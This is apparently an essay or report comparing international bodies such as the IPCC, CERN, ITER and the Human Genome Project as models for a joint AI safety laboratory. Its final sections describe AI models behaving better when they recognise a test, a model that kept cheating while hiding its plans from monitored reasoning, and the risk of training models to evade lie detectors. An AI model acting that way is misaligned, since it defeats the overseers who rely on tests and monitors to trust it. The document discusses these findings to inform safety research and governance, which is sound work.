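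A panel can therefore keep up with major events, provided governments don't have to agree on every line. Its members can also work fast and still be careful. Several of the panel's members warned against apocalyptic language when they presented the brief, and Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*.

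The panel gives up the acceptance that the IPCC gains from its slow procedure. No government has endorsed the panel's findings sentence by sentence, and the United States, where most leading AI developers are based, voted against its appointment. It might help if experts published quickly under their own authority and governments separately negotiated a short statement every year or two on the findings that change least.

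### Why a panel cannot replace a laboratory

When the IPCC began work, it had decades of public research to assess. Charles Keeling had started measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Since the 1990s, modelling centres around the world have run common experiments and shared the results. Private companies also studied the climate, and Geoffrey Supran and colleagues (2023) found that internal projections by Exxon's scientists were about as accurate as independent ones. Scientists outside Exxon could reach the same conclusions without seeing its private memos, because they could study the same atmosphere.

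The developer of a closed AI model controls the system that outside researchers need to study. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025, and that government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share. Examining a model's internal activity is a promising way to detect dishonesty, but outsiders can't do this without deeper access. Even the brief on Hugging Face depended on evidence from OpenAI and the investigators it had allowed in.

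Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, considers an IPCC for AI more feasible than a CERN for AI because it would cost less and suit a field whose researchers work in many places. He is probably right about feasibility, but a panel that only assesses published work would not add to the research he wants. He wants a cycle in which research reveals risks and regulators respond, and he measures the quantity of that research by the number of experiments.

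In his own example, American car insurers fund a safety institute where a core group of fewer than ten engineers and scientists designs and runs the crash tests. The institute can buy the cars it wrecks from a dealer, but nobody can buy a closed frontier model to take apart.

A panel can make a laboratory more useful by identifying which experiments are missing. For example, to find out how much AI helps novices with dangerous biology, researchers have to compare novices working with and without it, using harmless substitutes for the dangerous materials. A laboratory could run this experiment on open-weight models without anyone's permission, but it would need the developers' cooperation to test closed models.

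## The history of CERN and of three other joint projects

After the Second World War, governments were eager to fund atomic science but reluctant to share it because of its military uses. CERN's founders avoided this problem by choosing a branch of physics with no obvious military use. Several of them had got to know one another during negotiations over the failed Baruch Plan, a far more ambitious scheme for international control of atomic energy.

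### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee advising the American government published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, wrote much of it. The committee thought that inspections alone would fail because much of the work needed to produce nuclear power is also needed to make a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess each country's intentions. The committee therefore proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. If a government seized one of the plants, other countries would know at once that it was planning to build a bomb.

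The authority would also do research on atomic explosives, so that it always knew at least as much as a state trying to cheat. The same reasoning supports a joint frontier laboratory, since people who train the most capable models are better able to recognise their dangers than visiting inspectors.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented an amended version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and it tested two in the Pacific that July while the talks continued. The Soviet Union was unwilling to let an authority with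 a pro-American majority run part of its industry and inspect its territory. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The plan might have failed no matter who presented it, because Stalin had made the bomb an urgent priority in August 1945. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the episode in 2021 for lessons about powerful technologies, concluded that a radical scheme can win broad support when a technology is dangerous enough, but that the support may be weak or cynical. This is most worrying for proposals to move all frontier training into one joint laboratory, because the leading states would have to give up their lead. They would have to give up much less for a joint safety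 laboratory.

### How twelve governments founded CERN

According to *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (Kowarski, 1961), the UN talks taught European physicists to work with diplomats. Lew Kowarski was one of those physicists and later helped to run CERN. The physicists needed a particle accelerator, which drives particles to very high speeds so that scientists can study their collisions. A new one in California had begun producing discoveries, but by about 1950 no European country seemed willing to pay for a machine that could compete. Meanwhile, politicians were looking for joint projects that would make European unity visible.

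The first public proposal came at a cultural conference in Lausanne on 9 December 1949, where Raoul Dautry, the administrator of France's atomic energy commission, read out a message from the French Nobel laureate Louis de Broglie. De Broglie wanted a laboratory with more resources than any national one. He didn't mention nuclear physics, although Dautry did in his own speech. Over the next few months, the physicists settled on the study of high-energy particles. Because the field was related to atomic energy, it could benefit from governments' enthusiasm, but it was different enough from uranium fission to avoid most of the secrecy.

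In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi put forward a resolution at a conference of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, in Florence. It authorised the agency to help set up regional laboratories for research too large for any one country. The resolution did not name a field of science, but *An Atomic Center in Europe Is Urged* (The New York Times, 1950) reported that Rabi proposed a nuclear physics laboratory in Western Europe.

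The physicists Pierre Auger, who directed UNESCO's work in the natural sciences, and Edoardo Amaldi, who led a research group in Rome, turned the resolution into a plan. They had very little money at first. According to *Cern's Early History Revisited* (Khan, 2005), the head of Italy's research council gave about $3,200 at a meeting in December 1950, and contributions from France and Belgium brought the total to about $10,000. Auger then chose his own scientific advisers instead of asking governments to appoint them, as was usual. In May 1951 the advisers considered building two accelerators, one as powerful as any in the world and a smaller, conventional one that would let Europeans start experiments sooner.

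Some of Europe's leading physicists, including Niels Bohr in Copenhagen and James Chadwick in Britain, doubted that starting a laboratory from scratch was practical. Others suggested building it around an existing centre such as Bohr's. Amaldi and his colleagues adopted part of this idea and planned for Bohr to lead theoretical work in Copenhagen and for young researchers to train at existing laboratories until the new machines were ready.

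On 15 February 1952, eleven governments signed an agreement creating a provisional council. UNESCO had invited all its European members to the talks, but the countries of Eastern Europe did not reply. According to CERN, the signatories sent news of the agreement to Rabi, who had initiated the project. Amaldi became secretary-general, and in October the council chose Geneva for the laboratory over Copenhagen, Arnhem and a site near Paris.

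Twelve states approved the permanent convention in Paris on 1 July 1953. The conference record on Overheid.nl (1953), a Dutch government website, shows that they included West Germany, Britain and communist Yugoslavia. Ratification took another 15 months. Meanwhile, the staff moved to Geneva, drew up specifications and began excavating the site in May 1954. This work would have been wasted if the governments had refused to ratify, but the provisional body spent only 3.7 million Swiss francs in all, under 3% of the 130 million it expected the laboratory to cost over seven years.

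The convention came into force on 29 September 1954. CERN completed its larger accelerator in November 1959, almost ten years after de Broglie's message. Developers would release and replace many generations of AI models over a period that long.

### What the United States wanted

Rabi had the State Department's authorisation when he spoke in Florence. *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (Krige, 2004) gives several reasons why the American government approved. American scientists had built radar and the atomic bomb partly on European discoveries, and reviving European science would produce more. Some American physicists were returning to weapons work because President Truman had recently backed the development of the hydrogen bomb, so it was useful to have Europeans doing the basic research. An open laboratory would also let American visitors judge what European and Soviet scientists knew,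 which Krige describes as informal intelligence gathering.

The most important reason was probably West Germany. The United States wanted to rebuild the country as a barrier to communism without reviving German militarism. A joint laboratory would help German physicists recover while limiting them to non-military research. The French were promoting a laboratory with a reactor, but Krige (2005), replying to letters in *CERN's Early History Revisited*, points out that it would have had to exclude Germany, which the Allies still banned from building reactors. Rabi's own explanation was that reactors would tempt governments to put their national interests, and their private dealings with Washington, ahead of the joint project. Both explanations help to account for why CERN has accelerators but no reactor.

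Konrad Seifert gives a livelier version of this history in a blog post supporting a European CERN for AI, which he calls a patchwork of inferences and "~propaganda". He is right that de Broglie did little beyond lending his name, and that the Americans wanted to include West Germany and exclude reactors. But he suggests that the US Department of Defense helped to draft Rabi's resolution, and that CERN may have delayed French nuclear weapons by two to ten years. Krige's article doesn't support either claim. It mentions only the State Department's authorisation. France had its own atomic programme outside CERN and tested a bomb in 1960. Seifert also says the council moved from Copenhagen to Switzerland in 1954, although the 1952 agreement had already given it a seat in Geneva.

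He credits Amaldi, more than Auger, with winning governments over. Kowarski gives Auger much of the credit for the project's ambition and its unusual procedure, while Khan emphasises Amaldi. In a second letter headed *Cern's Early History Revisited*, former director-general Herwig Schopper (2005) says that Rabi's declaration mostly summarised earlier proposals, including one that the Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont had promoted among politicians. The official *History of CERN*, which Krige co-wrote, traces several independent initiatives. According to *Blazing the Trail to CERN, 1949-54*, The Scientist's review of the first volume, these initiatives merged without resolving all the differences between their supporters.

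CERN's founders had the approval of the United States, which led the field, although it gave them no money and never joined. Founders of an AI laboratory would have more trouble getting American approval, because the American government opposes global governance of AI.

### Rules, money and experiments

The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires CERN to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government. Member states agree to help exchange scientific information, but a state can withhold anything it thinks would harm its security. This exception matters little in particle physics, but in an AI laboratory states could use it to withhold the most important information, such as what their intelligence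 agencies know about a model's ability to attack computer networks.

Each member sends up to two delegates to the governing council and has one vote. Ordinary questions require a simple majority, a new research programme requires two-thirds of all members, and admitting a new member requires unanimous approval. Frazier notes that in practice the council usually seeks consensus.

Richer countries pay more but don't get extra votes. Apart from adjustments for special circumstances, the rule is

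a state's share of the cost = its average national income ÷ the total for all members

The average covers the three latest years with available figures. For 2026, CERN set Germany's share at 20.4% and France's at 13.0%, or about 252 million and 160 million Swiss francs. Together they provide a third of the money but have only two of the 25 votes. Large contributors have more influence in the Finance Committee, which advises the council. When the committee voted on this year's progress report, for example, it needed the support of members providing at least 51% of contributions, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). The council needed only a simple majority.

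Contributions for 2026 total about 1.23 billion francs, a little over two francs for each person living in the member states. Countries that join late have to pay towards equipment others have already bought, which makes waiting less tempting. Slovenia became the 25th member in June 2025 and paid an extra 4.1 million francs, or 1.25 times its annual contribution (Brouwer, 2026, *Annual Progress Report status for 2025*).

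Frazier admires CERN's members for contributing without any guarantee that CERN will spend the money in their own countries. This was truer in CERN's early decades than it is today. CERN now has a target for how much of its spending on supplies returns to members' industries, and it reports in its *Annual Procurement Report 2025* that it met the target for the second year running.

CERN's own staff, roughly 2,500 people, mainly build and run the machines. Most of the scientists who use them are visitors whose universities pay their salaries. At the end of 2024 there were more than 12,400 such users, including 7,704 from institutes in member states, according to CERN (2025). Another 2,101 came from American institutes, more than from any member state, although the United States has no vote.

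To run an experiment, a group of scientists, often from dozens of universities, sends CERN a letter of intent and then a detailed proposal. A committee of physicists examines the science, the cost and whether the equipment will work. It then advises the Research Board, chaired by the director-general, which makes the decision. The universities and their national funders usually pay for most of a large detector. In 1993 the committee for the Large Hadron Collider considered three designs for large general-purpose detectors and chose two, ATLAS and CMS. In 2012 both teams announced that they had found a new particle, the Higgs boson. Because they had used different equipment, the two results together were much more convincing than either alone. An AI safety laboratory could similarly have two teams test the same model separately.

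CERN's next accelerator would need a 91-kilometre tunnel and cost about 15 billion francs, according to CERN. CERN's regular budget would cover most of that, but the project also needs outside money. Bursa's *Private sector enters, for the first time, into major CERN projects* (2025) reports that private donors pledged €860 million in December 2025, the first such contribution to a CERN project. The council hopes to decide on the accelerator by 2028, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026).

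### The end of cooperation with Russia

For decades CERN worked with physicists on both sides of the Cold War. In 1967 it signed an agreement to do experiments at a new Soviet accelerator, and cooperation continued through the invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. In response to the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, and CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire on 30 November 2024. About 500 researchers at Russian institutes lost access unless they found a post elsewhere.

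The break was incomplete because Russian citizens working for institutes in other countries could stay, and the council kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research near Moscow, an international laboratory that depends mostly on Russian money. Ukraine, an associate member, objected to that decision. CERN (2026) has waived Ukraine's contribution for this year and asked the full members to make up the difference.

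For about a year, the collaborations at the Large Hadron Collider put new papers online without lists of authors, because their members couldn't agree whether to name Russian institutes.

Chatham House treats Russia's suspension as a strength, because it shows that CERN's council can respond when a state behaves badly. It is also a warning for an AI laboratory, which could lose more than CERN did. CERN could replace Russia's equipment and staff, since Russia was never a full member and the machines were in Switzerland and France. A safety laboratory that lost the United States or China would lose access to that country's closed models, and probably most of its ability to find out how dangerous they were.

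### Which of CERN's conditions hold for AI safety research

Kowarski attributes CERN's success to three choices. The founders wanted a specific and very ambitious machine, scientists took part in every stage of the planning, and a small provisional body began work before the permanent one legally existed. The founders of an AI laboratory could easily copy the last two.

CERN also benefited from circumstances that are harder to reproduce. In his project for the AI governance course, Wright warns that the comparison can make people wrongly think they know how to create an organisation for AI. He uses mechanism mapping, which sets out the steps by which a programme worked and checks whether each would work elsewhere. Roughly, CERN worked because states wanted a machine that none of them would buy alone, and they could share it without endangering their security or their industries. Scientists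 also agreed on what to build, and the best of them came because Europe had no better place to do the work.

| Condition | CERN in the 1950s | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment too costly for one state | Yes | Partly, for work on very large models |
| Little commercial or military value | Yes, once the founders had ruled out reactors | Only for some topics |
| An agreed scientific goal | Mostly | No |
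| No private rival | Yes | No |

The cost of equipment is a weaker reason to cooperate on AI than it was in physics. Half an accelerator is useless, so two states that can each afford half of one must pool their money or go without, whereas a state with half as many chips can still do half as many experiments. Chatham House points out that being able to add compute gradually would let an AI laboratory grow faster than a large physics project. But it also makes it easier for states to work alone, as Britain does with AISI. Frazier argues that an international body is still necessary because data, compute and experts are scarce. He is most persuasive about poorer countries, which might otherwise have to rely on rich ones to study the risks for them. Pooling would also help with experiments that require training or altering very large models.

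Even in physics, joint projects are useful not only because they share the cost but also because they make an expensive machine easier for each government to defend. The United States could have afforded the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator in Texas, but Congress cancelled it in 1993. According to Frazier, CERN was working on a similar machine at about an eighth of the cost.

The greatest difference is in commercial and military value. Frazier describes how the United States has restricted China's access to AI chips and persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to limit exports too. Even close allies find it hard to share sensitive research. He notes that American law keeps Japanese citizens out of some projects that the US government sponsors. He doubts that states would give an AI laboratory the resources that CERN's members gave theirs.

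But CERN's founders were partly responsible for its low military value. Nuclear science was highly sensitive, and they chose a part of it that governments could share. An AI laboratory could make a similar choice. It might study how to measure whether a model is deceiving its testers, or how to trace a model's internal reasoning, and leave hacking and biological weapons to national agencies. Rival states could share a test for deception without telling each other how to build a stronger model. This would, however, exclude some of the most urgent subjects. CERN's founders could leave out reactors because they mainly wanted to understand particles, whereas governments would fund an AI safety laboratory to prevent a disaster.

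Members of an AI safety laboratory would find it difficult to agree on a goal. CERN's planners could specify an accelerator of at least 10 billion electronvolts and check whether they had built it, but AI safety has no equivalent number. Frazier asks whether a laboratory would only evaluate models that companies submitted or also invent ways to make them safer, and he expects some members to become less willing to participate each time the laboratory's mission grows. Chatham House adds that AI safety involves values and effects on society that technical tests can't capture. Still, a laboratory doesn't need everyone to agree on what safety means. Bohr and his colleagues needed to agree only on CERN's first machines, and they continued to disagree about CERN after work had begun.

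Competition from private companies is harder to overcome. A European physicist in 1954 couldn't go to a company with a better accelerator, but an AI researcher today can earn far more at a company that has the newest models and the compute to study them. Chatham House fears that researchers at a separate laboratory would be further from the systems they needed to understand, and that working "behind the curve" could put off good candidates. A laboratory could offer some of them more freedom to publish, but it would also need model access that the companies couldn't withdraw after an embarrassing result.

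Frazier also attributes CERN's success partly to several members closing their national particle physics laboratories and moving the money and people to CERN. Advocates of a CERN for AI rarely discuss this. The equivalent would be for Britain to hand much of AISI's work to a joint laboratory, which would be hard for a government that sees the institute as a source of national influence.

### ITER and the cost of contributions in kind

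ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. It is designed to release energy by fusing forms of hydrogen, as the sun does. China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006. These members include the main rivals in AI, so ITER represents them better than CERN does. It also has a clear goal and costs more than most governments would pay alone.

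Fusion could be commercially valuable, however, and each member wanted its own companies to learn how to build the reactor. The EU agreed to cover about 45% of the construction cost and the other six members about 9% each, mostly by making parts instead of sending money. Members also divided the work on some of the most important components. For example, factories in Europe and South Korea make sections of the same steel vessel, and these sections have to fit together to within millimetres.

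The arrangement made ITER acceptable to its members but hard to manage. The central organisation was responsible for the whole reactor, while seven separate agencies controlled the contracts for its parts. A management review in 2013 criticised this division of authority, and a new director-general later gained more power over the agencies. In 2022 engineers were dealing with cracks in cooling pipes and sections of the vessel that didn't fit properly.

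In 2006 ITER's members expected construction to cost about €5 billion and operation to begin in 2016. By 2016 the estimated cost had reached about €20 billion. In 2024 managers announced a schedule that added €5 billion to the cost and postponed the start of research to 2034. Experiments with the fuel needed to produce large amounts of fusion energy will have to wait until 2039. Nobody knows the exact total cost, because each member pays its own manufacturers and doesn't have to publish what they charge. Private companies, most of them founded long after the members agreed on the design, now hope to produce net energy from fusion before ITER does.

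ITER's problems are a good reason for an AI laboratory to ask its members for cash. Contributing compute would be less risky than contributing reactor parts, because a laboratory can often replace one supplier's chips with another's. Access to a closed model is more like a section of ITER's vessel, since only one company can provide it and the experiment has to wait if that company is late.

ITER has nevertheless held together politically. Russia is still a full member and has continued to deliver parts since the invasion of Ukraine. Because Russia makes components that ITER needs, removing Russia would be much harder than ending its agreement with CERN. Contributions in kind can therefore keep rivals working together, even though they make the project slower and more expensive.

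### The Human Genome Project and its private rival

The Human Genome Project never had a central laboratory. The US government began it in 1990, aiming to read all three billion letters of human DNA within 15 years for about $3 billion. It eventually involved 20 centres in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China. Governments and charities paid for the centres in their own countries. The scientists divided the work among the centres, often by chromosome, and set common standards, including a maximum of one error in 10,000 letters for the finished sequence.

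In 1996 the leading scientists of the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed to put longer DNA sequences online, preferably within 24 hours of producing them and without patenting them first. This prevented any country or centre from keeping useful results to itself, and let others check the work almost immediately.

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a new company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years for about $300 million and sell access to the data. The public project responded by moving its target for a finished sequence from 2005 to 2003 and adding an earlier rough draft. Celera could use the public data but restricted how public scientists used its own. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003.

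Competition probably made both sides faster, but Celera's restrictions held back later work. The economist Heidi Williams (2013) compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that were public from the start. Restrictions on a gene lasted two years at most, because the public project sequenced it again, but they reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%. This is strong evidence for having a public project alongside a private one, even if the private one is faster.

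The genome project also shows that countries can share research without a treaty or a joint building. National AI safety institutes could do the same by dividing up experiments, agreeing on how to report errors and releasing most results quickly. They should hold back some results, such as a new way to get round a model's safeguards, until the developer has had time to fix the problem.

AI safety researchers would have a harder time with a private rival than the genome scientists did. Celera couldn't stop anyone else from sequencing human DNA, so the public project needed only money and machines to catch up. The project also had a fixed goal, a complete sequence, whereas AI safety researchers have to redo at least some of their work whenever a company releases a new kind of model.

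## Designs for a joint safety laboratory

The Human Genome Project gave away data that a company wanted to sell. Supporters of a joint safety laboratory hope to do the same with knowledge about how AI systems fail. Companies have less reason to produce this knowledge and sometimes have reason to withhold it.

### Why companies might do too little safety research

AI safety research can protect people who did not pay for it. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, suggest that safety research may be underfunded for this reason, and that countries could make up the shortfall by funding it together. Suppose a project costs $10 million, and its results are worth $4 million to each of five AI companies and $100 million to everyone else. No company would pay for the project alone, even though it would be worth $20 million to the five together and $120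 million to the world as a whole.

The argument doesn't cover all safety research. Companies already pay for methods that improve their products, and findings they keep secret aren't public goods. The shortfall is probably worst for research that compares rival products or might embarrass its funder. Chatham House's examples are benchmarks for reliability, auditing tools and datasets for detecting harmful bias. Frazier adds research into hidden and unexpected risks, which has little commercial value.

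Companies can pool some of this work without governments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has a fund for independent safety research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that direct partnerships between companies allow closer cooperation, such as testing each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. The exercise was useful, but the two companies chose the tests, and either could decline to repeat it.

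Governments could also pay for research without building a laboratory. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a joint statement by leading scientists from East and West, who wanted states to treat AI safety as a global public good. They asked governments, companies and philanthropists to contribute to international funds for independent research.

A laboratory makes more sense for research that requires equipment or access that grants can't easily buy. For instance, to find out whether a training method makes a model more deceptive, researchers may have to train several large models that differ only in that method. Few universities could afford the compute, and a company would have to divert it from its next product. Access to the newest models matters too. When AISI ran its hacking exercise with seven models, five never went beyond the exercise, so researchers who had only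 those five would have found nothing wrong.

Rival governments might also trust findings from a jointly run laboratory that they wouldn't trust from each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American scientists measured an underground nuclear explosion in the Soviet Union and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada. The experiment helped the two governments agree on how to check a treaty limiting the size of tests. Each side brought its own instruments, so neither had to trust the other's figures. The American and Chinese governments would probably trust an AI test that their own researchers ran side by side more than one run by a laboratory that simply claimed to be neutral.

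Frazier doubts that a national body could be neutral. The task force that planned a shared computing facility for American AI researchers wrote about maintaining "American dominance" in the field. He expects Congress to judge such a facility by its contribution to that goal. Foreign experts might hesitate to join, and the law might not allow them to.

### The AI Safety Project

LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of the field, counts 49 proposals for new international AI bodies and sorts them into seven models. One of the clearest designs for a body limited to safety research is the AI Safety Project, which Ho and colleagues proposed in July 2023, three months before Hassabis's *Guardian* interview. Three of the paper's eleven authors worked at his company. The paper also proposes bodies that resemble the IPCC and the IAEA, so its proposals closely match Hassabis's list of three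 models.

The Project would study how to build and release advanced AI systems that are reliable and hard to misuse. Its researchers would measure what models can do and whether they behave as intended, develop training methods that reduce dangerous behaviour, and work out precautions for models in use, such as monitoring and plans for accidents. They would have ample compute and engineers, and would get models through agreements with the leading developers.

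Because views of the risk differ around the world, Ho and colleagues expected the Project to start with a small group, including the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society organisations. More countries would join later, so that developers everywhere would recognise and use its results. The Project would publish findings relevant to safety. If its researchers invented something else with commercial value, members could own it jointly or license it cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join.

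Ho and colleagues would vary researchers' access to models according to the research. Researchers who are developing a test or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave often need only send it questions through the developer's ordinary interface. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, requires access to the model's parameters, but Ho and colleagues think older, less sensitive models may be good enough.

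The design gives no budget or staff numbers, and the paper proposing it is cautious about the whole idea. The paper rates several kinds of international activity by whether they would help ensure safe AI development, giving standard-setting a "yes" and safety research a "maybe". It also suggests combining the Project with a panel like the IPCC, so that the panel could identify a missing experiment and ask researchers at the Project to run it.

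### Chatham House, Frazier and CIGI

Chatham House and Frazier discuss what a laboratory would need without offering a full blueprint.

| | Ho and colleagues | Chatham House | Frazier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Technical methods for making AI reliable and hard to misuse | Technical research, informed by work on values and effects on society | Finding AI risks of every kind, to guide regulators |
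| Members | A few governments, companies and other groups at first, more later | States, with equal votes as at CERN | Many states, and AI companies too |
| Funding | Shared contributions | Direct contributions from governments | Governments, private institutions and others |
| Staff | Leading researchers, some with second posts at companies | Researchers from several disciplines and countries | Experts from many countries and professions |
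| Model access | Agreements with developers, adjusted to each kind of study | Privileged access to models and training data | Voluntary participation by companies |
| Publication | Safety findings public | Open communication of research | Methods and findings mostly public |
| Security | Restricted membership, divided information, internal review | A recognised danger, with older models as a partial answer | Few trade or state secrets to protect |

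Elliot Jones's essay for Chatham House points out a legal advantage of intergovernmental organisations. They are usually immune from lawsuits, and the host country's police can't search their offices without permission. A company would find it hard to get a court order against an embarrassing report, and a government couldn't simply demand the laboratory's files. Immunity would also make it harder to hold the laboratory responsible if it leaked a model.

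Jones wants a wider definition of AI safety than Ho and colleagues use. He suggests that a representative sample of humanity could help decide what counts as harm, instead of leaving this to companies and academics. That would make the laboratory more legitimate but also give its members more to disagree about. He also fears that big technology companies could come to control the laboratory through their money and expertise. Equal votes for member states offer some protection, but not against a company that threatens to withdraw its models.

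Frazier argues that any international research body would need stable funding, varied expertise and independence. He worries about private donors who attach conditions to their gifts. He also notes that some countries pay their CERN contributions from their foreign policy budgets, which politicians are less likely to cut. He thinks an international body could publish more freely than a national one because it wouldn't have to protect trade or state secrets. This seems too optimistic, since any laboratory that studied closed models would hold highly valuable trade secrets.

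The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, takes secrecy more seriously. Its paper *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) treats Biosafety Level 4 laboratories as a precedent for running and governing an AI laboratory. Scientists in these laboratories study viruses such as Ebola in pressurised suits or through sealed cabinets, and filters clean the air before it leaves the building. The AI equivalent would be to run models on isolated machines and inspect everything that goes in or out.

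Containment often fails for ordinary reasons. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a high-security site at Pirbright in England, probably through leaking drains. Anthropic's models reached real companies in 2026 because of a misunderstanding about whether a test system had internet access. Cass-Beggs and his co-authors therefore have good reason to include plans for recognising and responding to global security threats. A laboratory that found an immediate danger would need to know beforehand which governments to tell.

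The CIGI laboratory would go beyond safety research, because it would also train very capable models itself. It builds on *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), which divides AI systems into four levels of risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, and developers of higher-risk ones would need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could develop and run very high-risk systems, and nobody could build extremely dangerous ones until adequate safety measures existed. A political council, a scientific commission, a monitoring agency and a procedure for settling disputes would support the scheme. A core group of countries could start it, but it would eventually have to cover every country. Because of its monopoly, the laboratory would need much stronger enforcement than the AI Safety Project.

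Two earlier proposals included safety but had other main aims. In 2022 researchers at Stanford University proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute, mainly to promote cooperation between allies. The United States and like-minded countries would pool resources through it and develop AI that reflected democratic values. In 2023 LAION, a German non-profit organisation, started a petition for a public supercomputer with at least 100,000 AI chips, mainly to end companies' control of the technology. Researchers would use it to train large open-source models and study their safety.

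### From a research question to a published result

Safety tests are misleading if a model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. The results show that models can often recognise a test, but not how much this changes their behaviour. A joint laboratory could measure that effect by running a common experiment on models from several developers.

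Researchers would begin by writing tasks in pairs. Both versions would give the model the same job and the same opportunity to break a rule, such as opening a file it has no permission to read. One version would contain signs of a test, like invented company names and suspiciously tidy data, while the other would look like ordinary work.

The laboratory might then run each version 2,000 times on models from five developers, wiping the system between runs so that one agent couldn't leave notes for the next. Suppose that one model breaks the rule in 2% of the test-like runs and 4% of the realistic ones. The margin of error on the difference, at 95% confidence, is

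1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 2,000 + 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 1.1 percentage points

so the true difference is probably between 0.9 and 3.1 points. With only 200 runs of each version, the margin would be 3.3 points and the result could easily be chance. Testing five models thoroughly would take 20,000 runs, some of which might last for hours, so the laboratory would need a good deal of compute even without training anything.

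The realistic version won't always fool the model, which means the 2-point difference understates how much its beliefs matter. Suppose further checks show that it took 80% of the realistic runs to be real, and 30% of the test-like ones. If the clues affect behaviour only by changing what the model believes, then

effect of belief = 2 points ÷ (0.8 − 0.3) = 4 points

To match both original figures, the model must break the rule in 4.8% of the runs it thinks are real and 0.8% of those it thinks are tests. It therefore breaks the rule six times as often when it thinks nobody is testing it, but an ordinary test would have given a rate of 2%.

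That calculation relies on a doubtful assumption, because the realistic tasks may also be harder or more tempting. Asking a model whether it suspects a test is also unreliable, because the question may raise suspicion or the answer may be deceptive. Researchers with access to the parameters could look for internal patterns that appear when a model treats a task as a test, then weaken those patterns without changing the task. If the model then broke the rule more often, its belief that it was being tested had probably been reducing violations. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that suppressing such patterns made some kinds of misbehaviour more common. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on a closed model unless the developer gives them its parameters, so a laboratory with good access would add most here.

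A second team would write its own tasks and analyse them separately. The laboratory could give developers 60 days to correct factual errors and fix any dangerous weakness, but no power to stop publication. It would then publish the method and the results for every model, including experiments that found no difference. It should keep some tasks secret, because future models might learn to recognise the published ones during training.

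Regulators could use the results to judge how far to trust a developer's own safety tests, though only for similar models and rules. The World Internet Conference's review, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), recommends that countries agree on test conditions and how to present results, and repeat tests as models and their uses change. It suggests that countries start with joint evaluations and exchanges of methods, and gradually move towards accepting one another's results. An experiment like this one would be a sensible first step because it reveals little about how to build a more powerful model.

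### Safety findings that improve capability

Much safety research helps people build more powerful models. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems to do what people preferred, in the hope that the systems would pursue the right goals. In 2022 OpenAI trained a language model in a similar way and reported that people preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, then helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT.

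Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, has argued that other researchers would soon have found something similar, and that safety researchers needed the technique to study harder problems. He may be right, but a joint laboratory couldn't use this defence for everything it published. With its large budget, it might discover things that others wouldn't have found for years, and publishing them would make them available to every developer at once.

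The laboratory could reduce the problem by choosing its topics carefully. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* concludes that rivals may be able to cooperate on verification methods and shared safety protocols. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much compute a developer used to train it, preferably without revealing the system. Improving verification does little to make models more capable.

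Even a good test can do harm if a developer trains a model to pass it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model for planning to cheat in its written reasoning. With too much of this training, the model kept cheating but learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning. A developer that trained its models against a published lie detector might similarly make them better at lying undetected. Keeping some tests secret would help, as would telling developers clearly not to use the others for training.

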